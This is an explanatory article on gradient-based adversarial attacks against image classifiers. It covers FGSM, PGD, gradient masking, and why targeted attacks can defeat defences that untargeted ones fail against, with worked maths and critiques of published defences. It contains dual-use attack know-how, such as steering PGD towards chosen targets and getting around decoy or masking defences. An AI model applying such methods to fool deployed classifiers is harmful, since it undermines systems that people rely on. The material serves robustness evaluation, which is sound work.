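# Targeted and untargeted gradient attacks, and when choosing a target defeats gradient masking

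## Classifiers, gradient attacks and gradient masking

A gradient attack tries to make a machine-learning classifier err. The attacker computes how the classifier's output responds to small changes in an input, then alters the input in the direction most likely to cause an error, usually too slightly for a person to notice. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the altered input any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns a class the attacker chose in advance. Researchers use both mainly to test defences, and they take a model's resistance as evidence that it is robust. This evidence is misleading when the model has gradient masking, which means that its gradients are useless to an attacker although inputs that fool it still exist. A targeted attack sometimes succeeds against such a model when an untargeted one fails.

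Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found that an imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction, and named the altered images adversarial examples.

### From pixels to a gradient

For example, a small classifier might sort 32×32-pixel colour photographs into three classes: cat, dog and ship. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so a photograph x is a list of 3,072 numbers. From these, the network computes a raw score z_i, called a logit, for each class i. The classifier outputs the class with the largest logit. For one photograph of a cat, the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for ship, so the output is "cat".

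The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

The three exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 0.4, which gives 87.6% for cat, 11.8% for dog and 0.6% for ship. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change these probabilities, but multiplying the logits does. Doubling them to 8, 4 and −2 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the probability of cat to 98.2%. Two networks can therefore predict the same class for every image but differ greatly in their apparent confidence.

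Cross-entropy measures how badly the model's probabilities fit a label c. It is −log p_c, with the natural logarithm, so it is near zero when the model gives c a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For the cat photograph, it is 0.13 for the label "cat" and 2.13 for the label "dog". Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy of correct labels, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the photograph. The attacker tries to raise the cross-entropy of the true class y in an untargeted attack, and to lower that of the target class t in a targeted attack.

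The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 derivatives, one for each number in the photograph. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases, so together they show how to change the photograph to raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure also used in training, computes all of them in one backward pass through the network.

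Single derivatives are usually small. Suppose they average 0.02 in size, and the attacker may move each number by at most 0.031, about eight of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale. Moving one number then changes the loss by about 0.0006. Moving all 3,072, each in the direction that raises the loss, adds about 1.9. If the slope stayed constant over that distance, the cross-entropy for "cat" would rise from 0.13 to about 2.06 and the probability of cat would fall to roughly 13%, low enough that some other class must win. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based the fast gradient sign method on this reasoning in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The method moves each number by the full permitted amount in one step, up where the derivative is positive and down where it is negative. In one of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images produced this way,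 with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Projected gradient descent

An attacker needs full access to a model to compute its exact gradient. Partly for this reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes to the input. In a white-box threat model, the attacker has complete knowledge of the classifier, its weights and any defence around it. If the defence draws fresh random numbers for each image, the attacker knows their distribution but not their values. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker, because white-box access allows the strongest attacks and because security engineers have long held that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design (Kerckhoffs' principle).

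A perturbation budget usually limits the size of the change to a bound ε under some norm. Under the maximum-change norm, written L-infinity, no single number in the input may change by more than ε, but all of them may change at once. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

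Under such a budget the standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It replaces the one large step with many small ones, because the slope changes along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started each run from a random point. In their version an untargeted attack goes as follows:

1. Add to every number in the photograph a random amount between −ε and +ε.
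2. Run the altered photograph through the network and compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step α, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Return any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection.
5. Go back to the second step, and stop when the classifier errs or the allotted steps run out.

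In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss, steps 2 to 4 are

x_new = Π[ x_old + α · sign(∇_x L(x_old, y)) ]

An implementation also keeps each colour value within the range a real image can have. Suppose a red value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value can then range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the derivative is positive for two steps in a row, it moves to 127 and then to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. The attack updates the other 3,071 numbers in the same way at the same time. Because a random start can be unlucky, an attacker can run the whole attack again from another random point, which is called a restart.

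PGD's step uses only the sign of each derivative, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack as long as its signs are right. If the gradient is exactly zero, the step leaves the photograph unchanged.

Against an undefended network, this is more than enough. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked a ResNet50, a common image network, on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 and steps a quarter of that size, and the median image needed three steps. Defended models are harder to attack because some images withstand thousands of steps. On others, PGD falls into a cycle, repeatedly stepping outside the permitted region and returning to the same few points, so more steps would not help.

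### What a failed attack can mean

Evaluators want to know a model's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every change within the budget. They cannot try every change. Croce and colleagues note in introducing the benchmark that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

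That count can be too high but never too low, because every adversarial image an attack finds proves that the model is vulnerable there, while the search may miss others that exist. Suppose the three-class model gets 90 of 100 test photographs right and PGD then fools it on 30 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 60%. If adversarial versions of another 25 photographs exist and PGD missed them, the true figure is 35%. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack gives a tighter one. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change can alter the answer on a given image, though Croce and colleagues add that these bounds are often well below the true figure. One more adversarial image does not refute a measured 60%, because, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, a figure of this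 kind already allows for individual failures.

High accuracy under attack sometimes means the model is strong and sometimes means the attack is weak. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training, and reported 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tried to break that defence along with several others. They could not invalidate its claims, and they list its accuracy as 47%.

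"Ensemble everything everywhere", a more recent defence, classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the results from several layers of the network. Its evaluation used AutoAttack, a battery of four attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced the battery and justified it partly by noting that, on some classifiers, some attacks fail dramatically while another works. On this defence, the whole battery overestimated robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reproduced a robust accuracy of about 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They then designed an attack around the defence's particular features, which lowered the accuracy to 11% on the same model with the same budget.

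Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss would not find much better solutions than PGD does. The experiment is good evidence about networks on which the loss climbs steadily during PGD, as it did on theirs, but poor evidence about networks whose gradients don't guide PGD toward higher loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites several later studies in which PGD with cross-entropy overestimated robustness.

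### Gradient masking and its three kinds

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by its closest match among stored examples and so gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, adds that a gradient can be useless because it is too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, but the adversarial examples remain in all of these cases.

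An experiment by Papernot and colleagues shows the difference. They trained a classifier on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with single sign steps of 0.3. Steps that followed the classifier's own gradient fooled it 10% of the time. They then trained a substitute network to imitate the classifier's answers and followed the substitute's gradient instead. This attack fooled the original classifier 39% of the time, although it used less information about it. When they trained the classifier with a budget of 0.3, both attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, as they should if the gain in robustness is real, at least against a one-step attack.

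Masking can arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), ordinary networks trained on voting datasets became so confident that the computed gradient was zero. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues showed that adversarial training can also cause masking by making the loss curve sharply around each data point, which misleads single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design necessarily causes, and they divide it into three kinds.

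Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because of an operation with no useful derivative. Goodfellow gives the very simple example of a staircase function that rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The picture looks the same and the classifier is as easy to fool as before, but the function's derivative is zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, where it does not exist. A defence called thermometer encoding works similarly. With ten levels, it replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the digits 1111110000, which stay the same under most small changes to the pixel. Numerical instability can also shatter gradients. Saturation can cause this instability when softmax gives one class a probability so near 1 that the others are almost 0. The best-known case is defensive distillation, a training method once thought to protect networks.

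Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness when they classify. One defence that Athalye and colleagues studied resizes each image to a random size and randomly pads it with zeros before passing it to the classifier. A gradient computed for one random draw is correct for that draw, but the defence makes a new draw each time it classifies. An attacker who relies on a single sample at each step therefore misjudges the true gradient.

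Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations. A defence called PixelDefend, for example, uses a model of what natural images look like to clean up each input in many successive steps before classification. Differentiating through these steps amounts to differentiating through an extremely deep network. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of the stages, and the product can be too small or too large to guide an attack well. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000.

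Such defences were common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

Most of those attacks worked by repairing the gradient or finding a substitute for it. Choosing a target is a much smaller change, but it can also make an attack stronger. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) gives an illustrative example in which ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds 75% of the time, while an attack that targets each wrong class in turn always succeeds. This is surprising because a targeted attack has a harder goal. An attack that gets a cat classified as a ship also succeeds as an untargeted attack, but an untargeted attack may get the cat classified as something else,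 such as a dog. Athalye and colleagues therefore describe targeted attacks as the strictly harder problem.

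## Two attacker goals: any wrong class or one chosen class

Someone trying to fool a face-recognition system may want to avoid identification or to pass as a specific other person. Researchers have built printed eyeglass frames that can do either, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Avoiding identification is an untargeted goal because any wrong answer will do, while impersonating a specific person is a targeted one.

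Vassilev and colleagues define both terms in this sense, but when they introduce such attacks in general, they describe the attacker's aim as changing the classification to a class of the attacker's choice, which fits only the targeted case. Theirs is the latest final edition. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December.

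### The two goals as sets of images

Take a photograph x whose true class is y, and let B be the set of all images within the perturbation budget around it. Write C(x') for the class that the classifier gives an image x'. A targeted attack with target t succeeds if it finds any image in the set

A_t = { x' in B : C(x') = t }

and an untargeted attack succeeds if it finds any image in the set

U = { x' in B : C(x') ≠ y }

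The model assigns every image in U some wrong class, so U is the union of the sets A_t over all the wrong classes. A targeted success therefore always counts as an untargeted one. U is empty exactly when every A_t is empty, so a model resists untargeted attack on a photograph if and only if it resists every targeted attack on it.

With only two classes, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong class. For example, a criminal who wants a malware detector to misclassify a malicious file has to get it labeled "benign". The goals differ once there are three classes, and they can differ greatly when there are a thousand, since an untargeted attack can then succeed with any of 999 wrong classes instead of one chosen class.

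Suppose an ideal attacker, who finds an adversarial image whenever one exists, attacks four cat photographs in the three-class model of cats, dogs and ships. On one photograph, no permitted change alters the answer. On two others, some change produces "dog" but none produces "ship". On the fourth, the attacker can produce either wrong answer. If any wrong answer counts, the attacker succeeds on three of the four photographs, and the model's robust accuracy is 25%. If the attacker must hit a target drawn at random from the two wrong classes for each photograph, the expected success rate is (0 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/4, or 50%. If the target is always "ship", the success rate is 25%, so the model appears to withstand 75% of attacks.

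The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let K be the number of classes, u the share of photographs on which an ideal untargeted attack succeeds, and s the success rate of an ideal attack with random targets. A vulnerable photograph has at least one wrong class within reach and at most K − 1, so it contributes between 1/(K − 1) and 1 to the average that makes up s. Hence

s ≤ u ≤ (K − 1) · s

where u can of course never exceed 100%. On CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, the untargeted rate can be up to nine times the random-target rate. On ImageNet it can be up to 999 times as high. Imagine an ImageNet model on which every photograph has exactly one wrong class within reach, perhaps a similar breed of dog. A random target would be the reachable one about 0.1% of the time. The model would withstand 99.9% of ideal random-target attacks and have a robust accuracy of zero.

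Real models may be nothing like this extreme case. But it shows that resistance to one random target is a much weaker claim than resistance to any error, and that the possible gap between the two grows with the number of classes.

### Easy and hard targets

The practical difference between the two goals depends on how much harder some targets are to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured this on undefended networks. Their attacks search for the smallest change that moves an image into a given class, with no fixed budget, so each target t has its own distance d_t from the original. The size of the smallest change that causes any error is the minimum of these distances.

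They report results for three ways of choosing the target. In the best case for the attacker, they attack every wrong class and keep the one that was easiest to reach. In the average case, they draw one wrong class at random. In the worst case, they attack every wrong class and keep the hardest. ImageNet has too many classes for this, so they approximate the best and worst cases by trying 100 randomly chosen targets, and label the results "untargeted" and "least likely".

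The table gives the average size of the change under the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. The table also gives the success rates of the one-step fast gradient sign method. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes.

| | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 change | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
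| CIFAR-10, L2 change | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 change | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, one-step success | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, one-step success | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet, one-step success | 100% | 2% | 0% |

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reached every target class it was given on all three datasets, but some targets required larger changes to the image than others. On ImageNet, a random target took three times as large a change as the easiest target, and the hardest took about seven times as large a change. On MNIST, the hardest target took only about twice as large a change as the easiest. The wider range on ImageNet is what one would expect, because a hundred candidates are more likely than nine to include both a very close class and a very remote one. The networks and image sizes also differ, however, so the number of classes need not be the whole explanation.

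All of these changes are tiny. The ImageNet network takes images of 299×299 pixels with three color values each, or 268,203 numbers. An L2 change of 2.22 spread evenly over all of them shifts each number by about one step on the 255-step brightness scale.

Combining a hard goal with a weak attack can make a vulnerable network look robust. Carlini and Wagner searched over step sizes for the one-step method and recorded a failure only if no size produced the target class, yet the method hit a random ImageNet target just 2% of the time. An iterative version of the same attack hit 99% of random targets and 98% of the least likely ones, so the targets were reachable. A single step moves in a straight line set by the gradient at the original photograph, and that line nearly always enters some wrong class but rarely a particular one. An evaluator who used only the one-step method with random targets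 would have found that this undefended network withstood 98% of attacks, even though the same method without a target fooled it every time.

### A stronger attack, a weaker defence claim

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones and leave them out of their study. They are comparing what each kind of attack lets an attacker do, rather than how often it succeeds, so their claim is consistent with the table, where the untargeted attack succeeds most often. Someone with a reliable targeted attack can also solve the untargeted problem by running the attack once for each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. An untargeted attack can't be used in a similar way to reach a chosen class. In a footnote, they describe an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for trying every target.

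A defence that is robust only to targeted attacks is weaker than one that is robust to untargeted attacks, because a model that never mistakes a cat for a ship may still mistake it for a dog. A model that no untargeted attack can fool is safe against every target. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) make this point in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, and add that an attack that can produce targeted examples is stronger than one that cannot. The attacker finds it harder to reach a chosen class than any wrong class, and the defender finds it easier to rule out one wrong class than all of them.

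The defence they were examining had been presented with the weaker claim. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained ImageNet classifiers on ordinary photographs and adversarial versions of them, as in adversarial training, and added a penalty for any difference between the logits of the two versions:

total loss = adversarial-training loss + λ · (average distance between z(x) and z(x'))

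Here z(x) is the list of logits for the original photograph, z(x') is the list for its adversarial version, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty was meant to teach the network that the two images are nearly the same, which it would not learn from a shared label alone.

Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, both in training and in testing, because ImageNet contains many similar classes, including breeds of dog that are hard to tell apart. An untargeted attack may only swap one breed for another, which is hardly a meaningful failure. They cite Athalye and colleagues, who had recommended targeted attacks on ImageNet for the same reason.

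Random targets are an odd way to address the reasonable worry about trivial errors. Suppose 100 of the 999 wrong classes for a photograph of a terrier are harmless confusions with other dogs. An attacker who wants a serious error can choose any of the remaining 899 classes, and will take whichever is easiest. This goal, "any wrong class outside the harmless group", is much closer to the untargeted goal than to the targeted one. In the notation above, evaluating it means checking whether the union of 899 sets is empty, while a random target tests just one of them. Engstrom and colleagues, including Athalye, add that the recommendation was for evaluating attacks, not for training a defence or showing that a defence is secure.

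Kannan and colleagues' main result was 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack, against 3.9% for their own version of adversarial training. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times what the RobustBench leaderboard now uses for ImageNet. They tried several attacks, aimed at either a random class or the model's least likely class, and reported the lowest resulting accuracy. Targeting the least likely class adds little for a defender who wants to know about untargeted errors, since that class tends to be the hardest to reach.

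The 27.9% is the share of images that the model still classified correctly. An image that ends up in a third class, neither the true one nor the target, counts as an error even though the attacker missed the target. The figure is therefore an upper bound on untargeted robust accuracy, as the result of any attack would be. There was reason to suspect that this bound was very loose, because the targets were random or remote and the attacks were short. They took at most ten steps of at most 2/255, so a pixel value could move no more than 20/255. A pixel value that started at the bottom of its permitted range could not reach the top, 32/255 away.

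Engstrom and colleagues attacked the pretrained models released with the defence's code. They first used the evaluation program that came with the models, where raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With random targets and the same budget of 16/255, the attack made the model predict the target class on 98.6% of images, and the model classified only 0.6% correctly. Without a target, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

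The two accuracies are nearly equal, so the choice of goal mattered little on this model. The budget was large enough for the attack to move almost every image into almost any class. How long the attack ran mattered more. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that the defence sometimes made it lower and bumpier close to the original image. PGD needed more steps to get through this region than on an undefended network, but at the full budget it reduced the accuracy of both networks to roughly zero. At a small budget, where the attack can reach only a few classes, the two goals could well have given different accuracies.

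Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the public models are not robust, but the 27.9% figure remains in dispute because outsiders have no model on which to check it.

Training against targets may also have weakened the defence itself. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the change that most raises the loss of the true class, so that the network trains on its worst errors. Kannan and colleagues instead looked for changes that lowered the loss of a chosen wrong class. If that class is far from the true one, the resulting image can be much less damaging than the worst one within the budget, and the network then trains on easier examples than an untargeted attacker would send. Engstrom and colleagues list this among several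 departures from the original method, but they did not test how much each contributed.

Xie and colleagues also used random targets to measure their 2019 defence, feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth an ImageNet network's internal representations of the image. The network's accuracy under these attacks is again an upper bound on its robust accuracy against an attacker who wants any error. A target drawn at random from the 999 wrong classes is seldom the easiest to reach, so the true figure could be a good deal lower, and we can't tell how much lower from random targets alone.

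### The goal and the method

In all of these examples, the attacker pursued a targeted goal by optimising towards the target. The goal and the method are separate choices, however, and an implementation of PGD keeps them in separate places. One part of the program decides how to move. It can climb the loss of the true class y, as in Mądry and colleagues' untargeted PGD, or descend the loss of a target t by reversing the sign of the step:

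x_new = Π[ x_old − α · sign(∇_x L(x_old, t)) ]

Another part of the attack checks whether it has succeeded, which means C(x_new) differs from y in an untargeted attack or equals t in a targeted one. The two parts don't have to match. An attacker who will accept any error can steer towards "ship" and stop as soon as the classifier outputs "dog". An attacker who needs "ship" could also just move away from "cat", but would reach "ship" only by luck.

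Aiming for one target makes an attack harder than it needs to be when any error would do. Carlini and Wagner's averages suggest that a typical ImageNet photograph has some wrong class at an L2 distance of about 0.32, while a typical random target lies at about 0.96. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker who commits to one random target may therefore fail on a photograph where an untargeted attack would have succeeded. An attacker who will accept any wrong class can instead pick a likelier target, such as the wrong class with the largest logit, or use the multi-targeted attack, which tries several targets in turn and takes more computation.

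The word "untargeted" is ambiguous. In a threat model, it describes which outcomes count as a success, but in an attack's documentation it often describes which loss the attack uses. Researchers can exploit this ambiguity, even unintentionally, by claiming that a defence stops attackers with the untargeted goal because it stops attacks that use the untargeted loss.

Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, proposed a defence of this kind, called Target Training. It doubles the number of outputs, so that a CIFAR-10 classifier has 20 instead of ten. During training, each photograph appears twice, once with its normal label and once with a duplicate label, so that a cat is both "cat" and "second cat". When the network classifies a new image, it adds the two probabilities in each pair and chooses the class with the largest sum:

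C(x) = the class i for which p_i + p_(i+k) is largest

where k is the original number of classes.

The duplicate label works as a decoy. On a photograph of a cat, the trained network might give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "second cat". An untargeted attack tries to make any other class score higher than "cat", and the easiest way is to move probability to "second cat". Suppose it reaches 1% for "cat" and 98% for "second cat". Judged by the 20 outputs, the attack has succeeded because the top class is now wrong. But the two probabilities still add up to 99%, and the classifier's final answer is still "cat". Lindqvist describes this as turning an untargeted attack into one targeted at a class from which the defender can recover the right answer.

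Lindqvist reports 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. An undefended network scored 84.3% on unaltered photographs. When accuracy under attack exceeds an ordinary network's accuracy without one, the attack most likely did almost nothing.

The decoys need no extra work against attacks that minimize the change to the image, because a duplicate of the original photograph is at distance zero and no adversarial image can be closer. PGD and the fast gradient sign method do not minimize the change, so Lindqvist trains the duplicate labels on adversarial images produced by the attack and assumes that the attacker will use an attack of the same kind.

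Lindqvist's threat model specifies an attacker who wants untargeted misclassification, so it excludes targeted attacks. It also assumes the attacker has complete knowledge of the classifier and of how the defence works. Whether these two conditions are consistent depends on what the exclusion of targeted attacks covers.

A defence that prevented all errors would also prevent each particular error, since U (any wrong class) contains every A_t (one chosen wrong class t). Including targeted attackers as well is therefore harmless but unnecessary.

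If it covers the targeted method, it contradicts the rest of the threat model. An attacker who wants any error and knows how the defence works also knows that "second cat" is useless, and can steer towards "dog" or "second dog" instead. If the summed probabilities then favour "dog", the result is the untargeted misclassification that the defence is supposed to prevent. The attacker doesn't need a target either, and could instead add up each pair of probabilities first and then raise the loss of the combined "cat" class, which removes the decoy from the calculation. A defender can reasonably limit what an attacker wants, knows or may change, but an attacker who has full knowledge and will accept any error is free to choose the loss. The 86.2% therefore describes the defence's performance against one way of searching and is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

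## The cross-entropy gradient with and without a target

An attacker who will accept any misclassification can either increase the cross-entropy loss for the true class or decrease it for a chosen target class. Both losses depend on the same logits, so their input gradients are weighted sums of the same logit gradients. The weights differ greatly when the classifier is very confident.

### Deriving the two gradients

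Write ∇z_i for the gradient of the logit z_i with respect to the input. By the definition of softmax, the cross-entropy of a label c is

−log p_c = −z_c + log(sum over j of exp(z_j))

The first term has the gradient −∇z_c. For the second, the chain rule divides the gradient of the sum by the sum itself. This turns each exp(z_j) into p_j:

∇ log(sum over j of exp(z_j)) = sum over j of p_j · ∇z_j

Adding the two gives

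∇(−log p_c) = (sum over j of p_j · ∇z_j) − ∇z_c

The probabilities add up to 1, so ∇z_c is the same as the sum over j of p_j · ∇z_c. Substituting this puts everything under one sum:

∇(−log p_c) = sum over j of p_j · ∇(z_j − z_c)

The term for j = c is zero. An untargeted attack climbs this loss for the true class y, so it follows

g_untargeted = sum over j ≠ y of p_j · ∇(z_j − z_y)

A targeted attack descends the loss for the target t, which is the same as climbing log p_t. The sign reverses, and the attack follows

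g_targeted = sum over j ≠ t of p_j · ∇(z_t − z_j)

Each term is a direction multiplied by a weight. For example, ∇(z_j − z_y) is the direction that raises the logit of class j fastest relative to that of the true class. The weights add up to 1 − p_y in the untargeted sum and 1 − p_t in the targeted sum.

For the cat photograph in the three-class example, with 87.6% for cat, 11.8% for dog and 0.6% for ship, the untargeted gradient is

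0.118 · ∇(z_dog − z_cat) + 0.006 · ∇(z_ship − z_cat)

with a total weight of 0.124. The gradient for the target "ship" is

0.876 · ∇(z_ship − z_cat) + 0.118 · ∇(z_ship − z_dog)

with a total weight of 0.994. The direction from cat towards ship appears in both, but its weight is about 150 times as large in the second.

### A very confident classifier

Every weight in the untargeted sum is the probability of a wrong class. As p_y approaches 1, all of these probabilities approach zero and the whole gradient vanishes with them. In the targeted sum, one of the weights is p_y itself. It approaches 1 while the others vanish, so

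g_targeted → ∇(z_t − z_y)

The attack is then left with the direction that raises the target fastest relative to the true class, at full strength.

The table gives both total weights for four values of p_y. The targeted weight also depends on how much of the remaining probability belongs to the target, so it appears as a range. The second column shows how much larger the true class's logit is than the other logit at each p_y when there are only two classes.

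| p_y | Lead in logits | Untargeted weight, 1 − p_y | Targeted weight, 1 − p_t | Targeted ÷ untargeted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.999 to 1 | 999 |
| 1 − 10^−8 | 18.4 | 10^−8 | 0.99999999 to 1 | about 100 million |

Softmax takes exponentials of the logits, so the untargeted weight shrinks rapidly down the table while the lead grows slowly. A network can reach the last row without being hard to fool. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports many images on which an attack such as the fast gradient sign method failed and the loss was below 10^−8. A loss that small corresponds to a p_y at least as high as in the last row. The paper concludes that a failed attack on such an image is not evidence of robustness.

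The total weight, 1 − p_y, is closely related to the length of the gradient but not equal to it. Backpropagation starts by computing the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. For the untargeted loss, these derivatives are p_y − 1 for the true class and p_j for each wrong class j. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) proves that the vector of these derivatives has length at least √(K/(K−1)) · (1 − p_y) for K classes. Its length is at most √2 · (1 − p_y), which occurs when a single wrong class has all the remaining probability. With ten classes, the length is therefore between 1.05 and 1.41 times the total weight.

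Backpropagation then multiplies each number in the list by the corresponding ∇z_i and adds up the results. Very long logit gradients could compensate for very small weights, but making a network more confident by enlarging its logits doesn't achieve this. Suppose someone multiplies the network's logits by ten, so that those of the cat photograph become 40, 20 and −10. The classifier makes the same decision on every image, and each ∇z_i becomes ten times as long, but the weight on the direction from cat to dog falls from 0.118 to about 2 × 10^−9. That part of the untargeted gradient becomes nearly six million times shorter, while the gradient of an attack with "dog" as its target becomes roughly eleven times longer.

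### With two classes, only the length differs

This account seems to explain why a target helps, but a classifier with two classes shows that it is incomplete. The only wrong class is then t, so each sum has a single term:

g_untargeted = p_t · ∇(z_t − z_y)

g_targeted = p_y · ∇(z_t − z_y)

Both gradients point in the same direction, and the targeted one is p_y/p_t times as long. Multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change the signs of its components, so in exact arithmetic, the two attacks take the same PGD sign steps and produce the same image if they start from the same point. The same is true of PGD under the L2 norm if the attacker rescales every gradient to a fixed length before taking a step.

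The classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* are a real two-class example, labelling each bubble on a ballot as "mark" or "non-mark". For one marked bubble, a network's logits were 18.516 for "mark" and −18.059 for "non-mark", which gives "non-mark" a probability of about 1.3 × 10^−16. The untargeted gradient has this same weight, while the gradient towards "non-mark" has a weight of almost 1. This difference doesn't affect a sign step. For a similar bubble, the logits were 49.218 and −48.582, so the untargeted weight should be about 3 × 10^−43. A sign step would still work in exact arithmetic, but the computed gradient was exactly zero because 32-bit arithmetic had rounded the smaller probability to zero.

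Saying that the untargeted gradient "vanishes" can therefore mean either that the gradient is tiny or that the computer returns zero for it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* makes the same distinction, noting that the size of a gradient does not in principle affect its sign.

The gradient's length does matter in an attack that adds a fixed multiple of the raw gradient to the image. With two classes and p_y at 1 − 10^−8, each untargeted step would move the image at most about a hundred-millionth as far as a targeted step, so the image would barely leave its starting point. An attacker could compensate with a much larger multiple, but would have to keep reducing it as p_y fell.

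A gradient's length can also matter in attacks with momentum, where each step follows a running total of past gradients. Long gradients contribute more to the total than short ones, even if the attack uses only the total's sign. Many implementations prevent this by rescaling each gradient before adding it.

### With more classes, the direction differs too

Once there are three classes, a target can change the direction of the step as well. Take one red value in the cat photograph, and suppose that raising it increases z_dog − z_cat at a rate of 0.02 and changes z_ship − z_cat at a rate of −0.03. The untargeted derivative is

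0.118 × 0.02 + 0.006 × (−0.03) ≈ +0.002

so the attack raises the red value. With "ship" as the target, the derivative is

0.876 × (−0.03) + 0.118 × (−0.05) ≈ −0.032

and the attack lowers it. The −0.05 is the rate for ship relative to dog. With "dog" as the target, the derivative is about +0.018, so the attack raises the value just as the untargeted attack does.

The agreement between "dog" and the untargeted attack is no accident. Dividing the untargeted gradient by its total weight removes the effect of its length:

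g_untargeted / (1 − p_y) = sum over j ≠ y of [p_j / (1 − p_y)] · ∇(z_j − z_y)

Each new weight is a wrong class's share of the total probability on the wrong classes. Dog's share is about 95%, so the untargeted attack is already close to an attack that targets "dog". Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and −2 raises this share to 99.8%. Scaling up a network's logits to make it more confident therefore brings the untargeted direction closer to that of the runner-up, the wrong class with the largest logit, even as the gradient shrinks.

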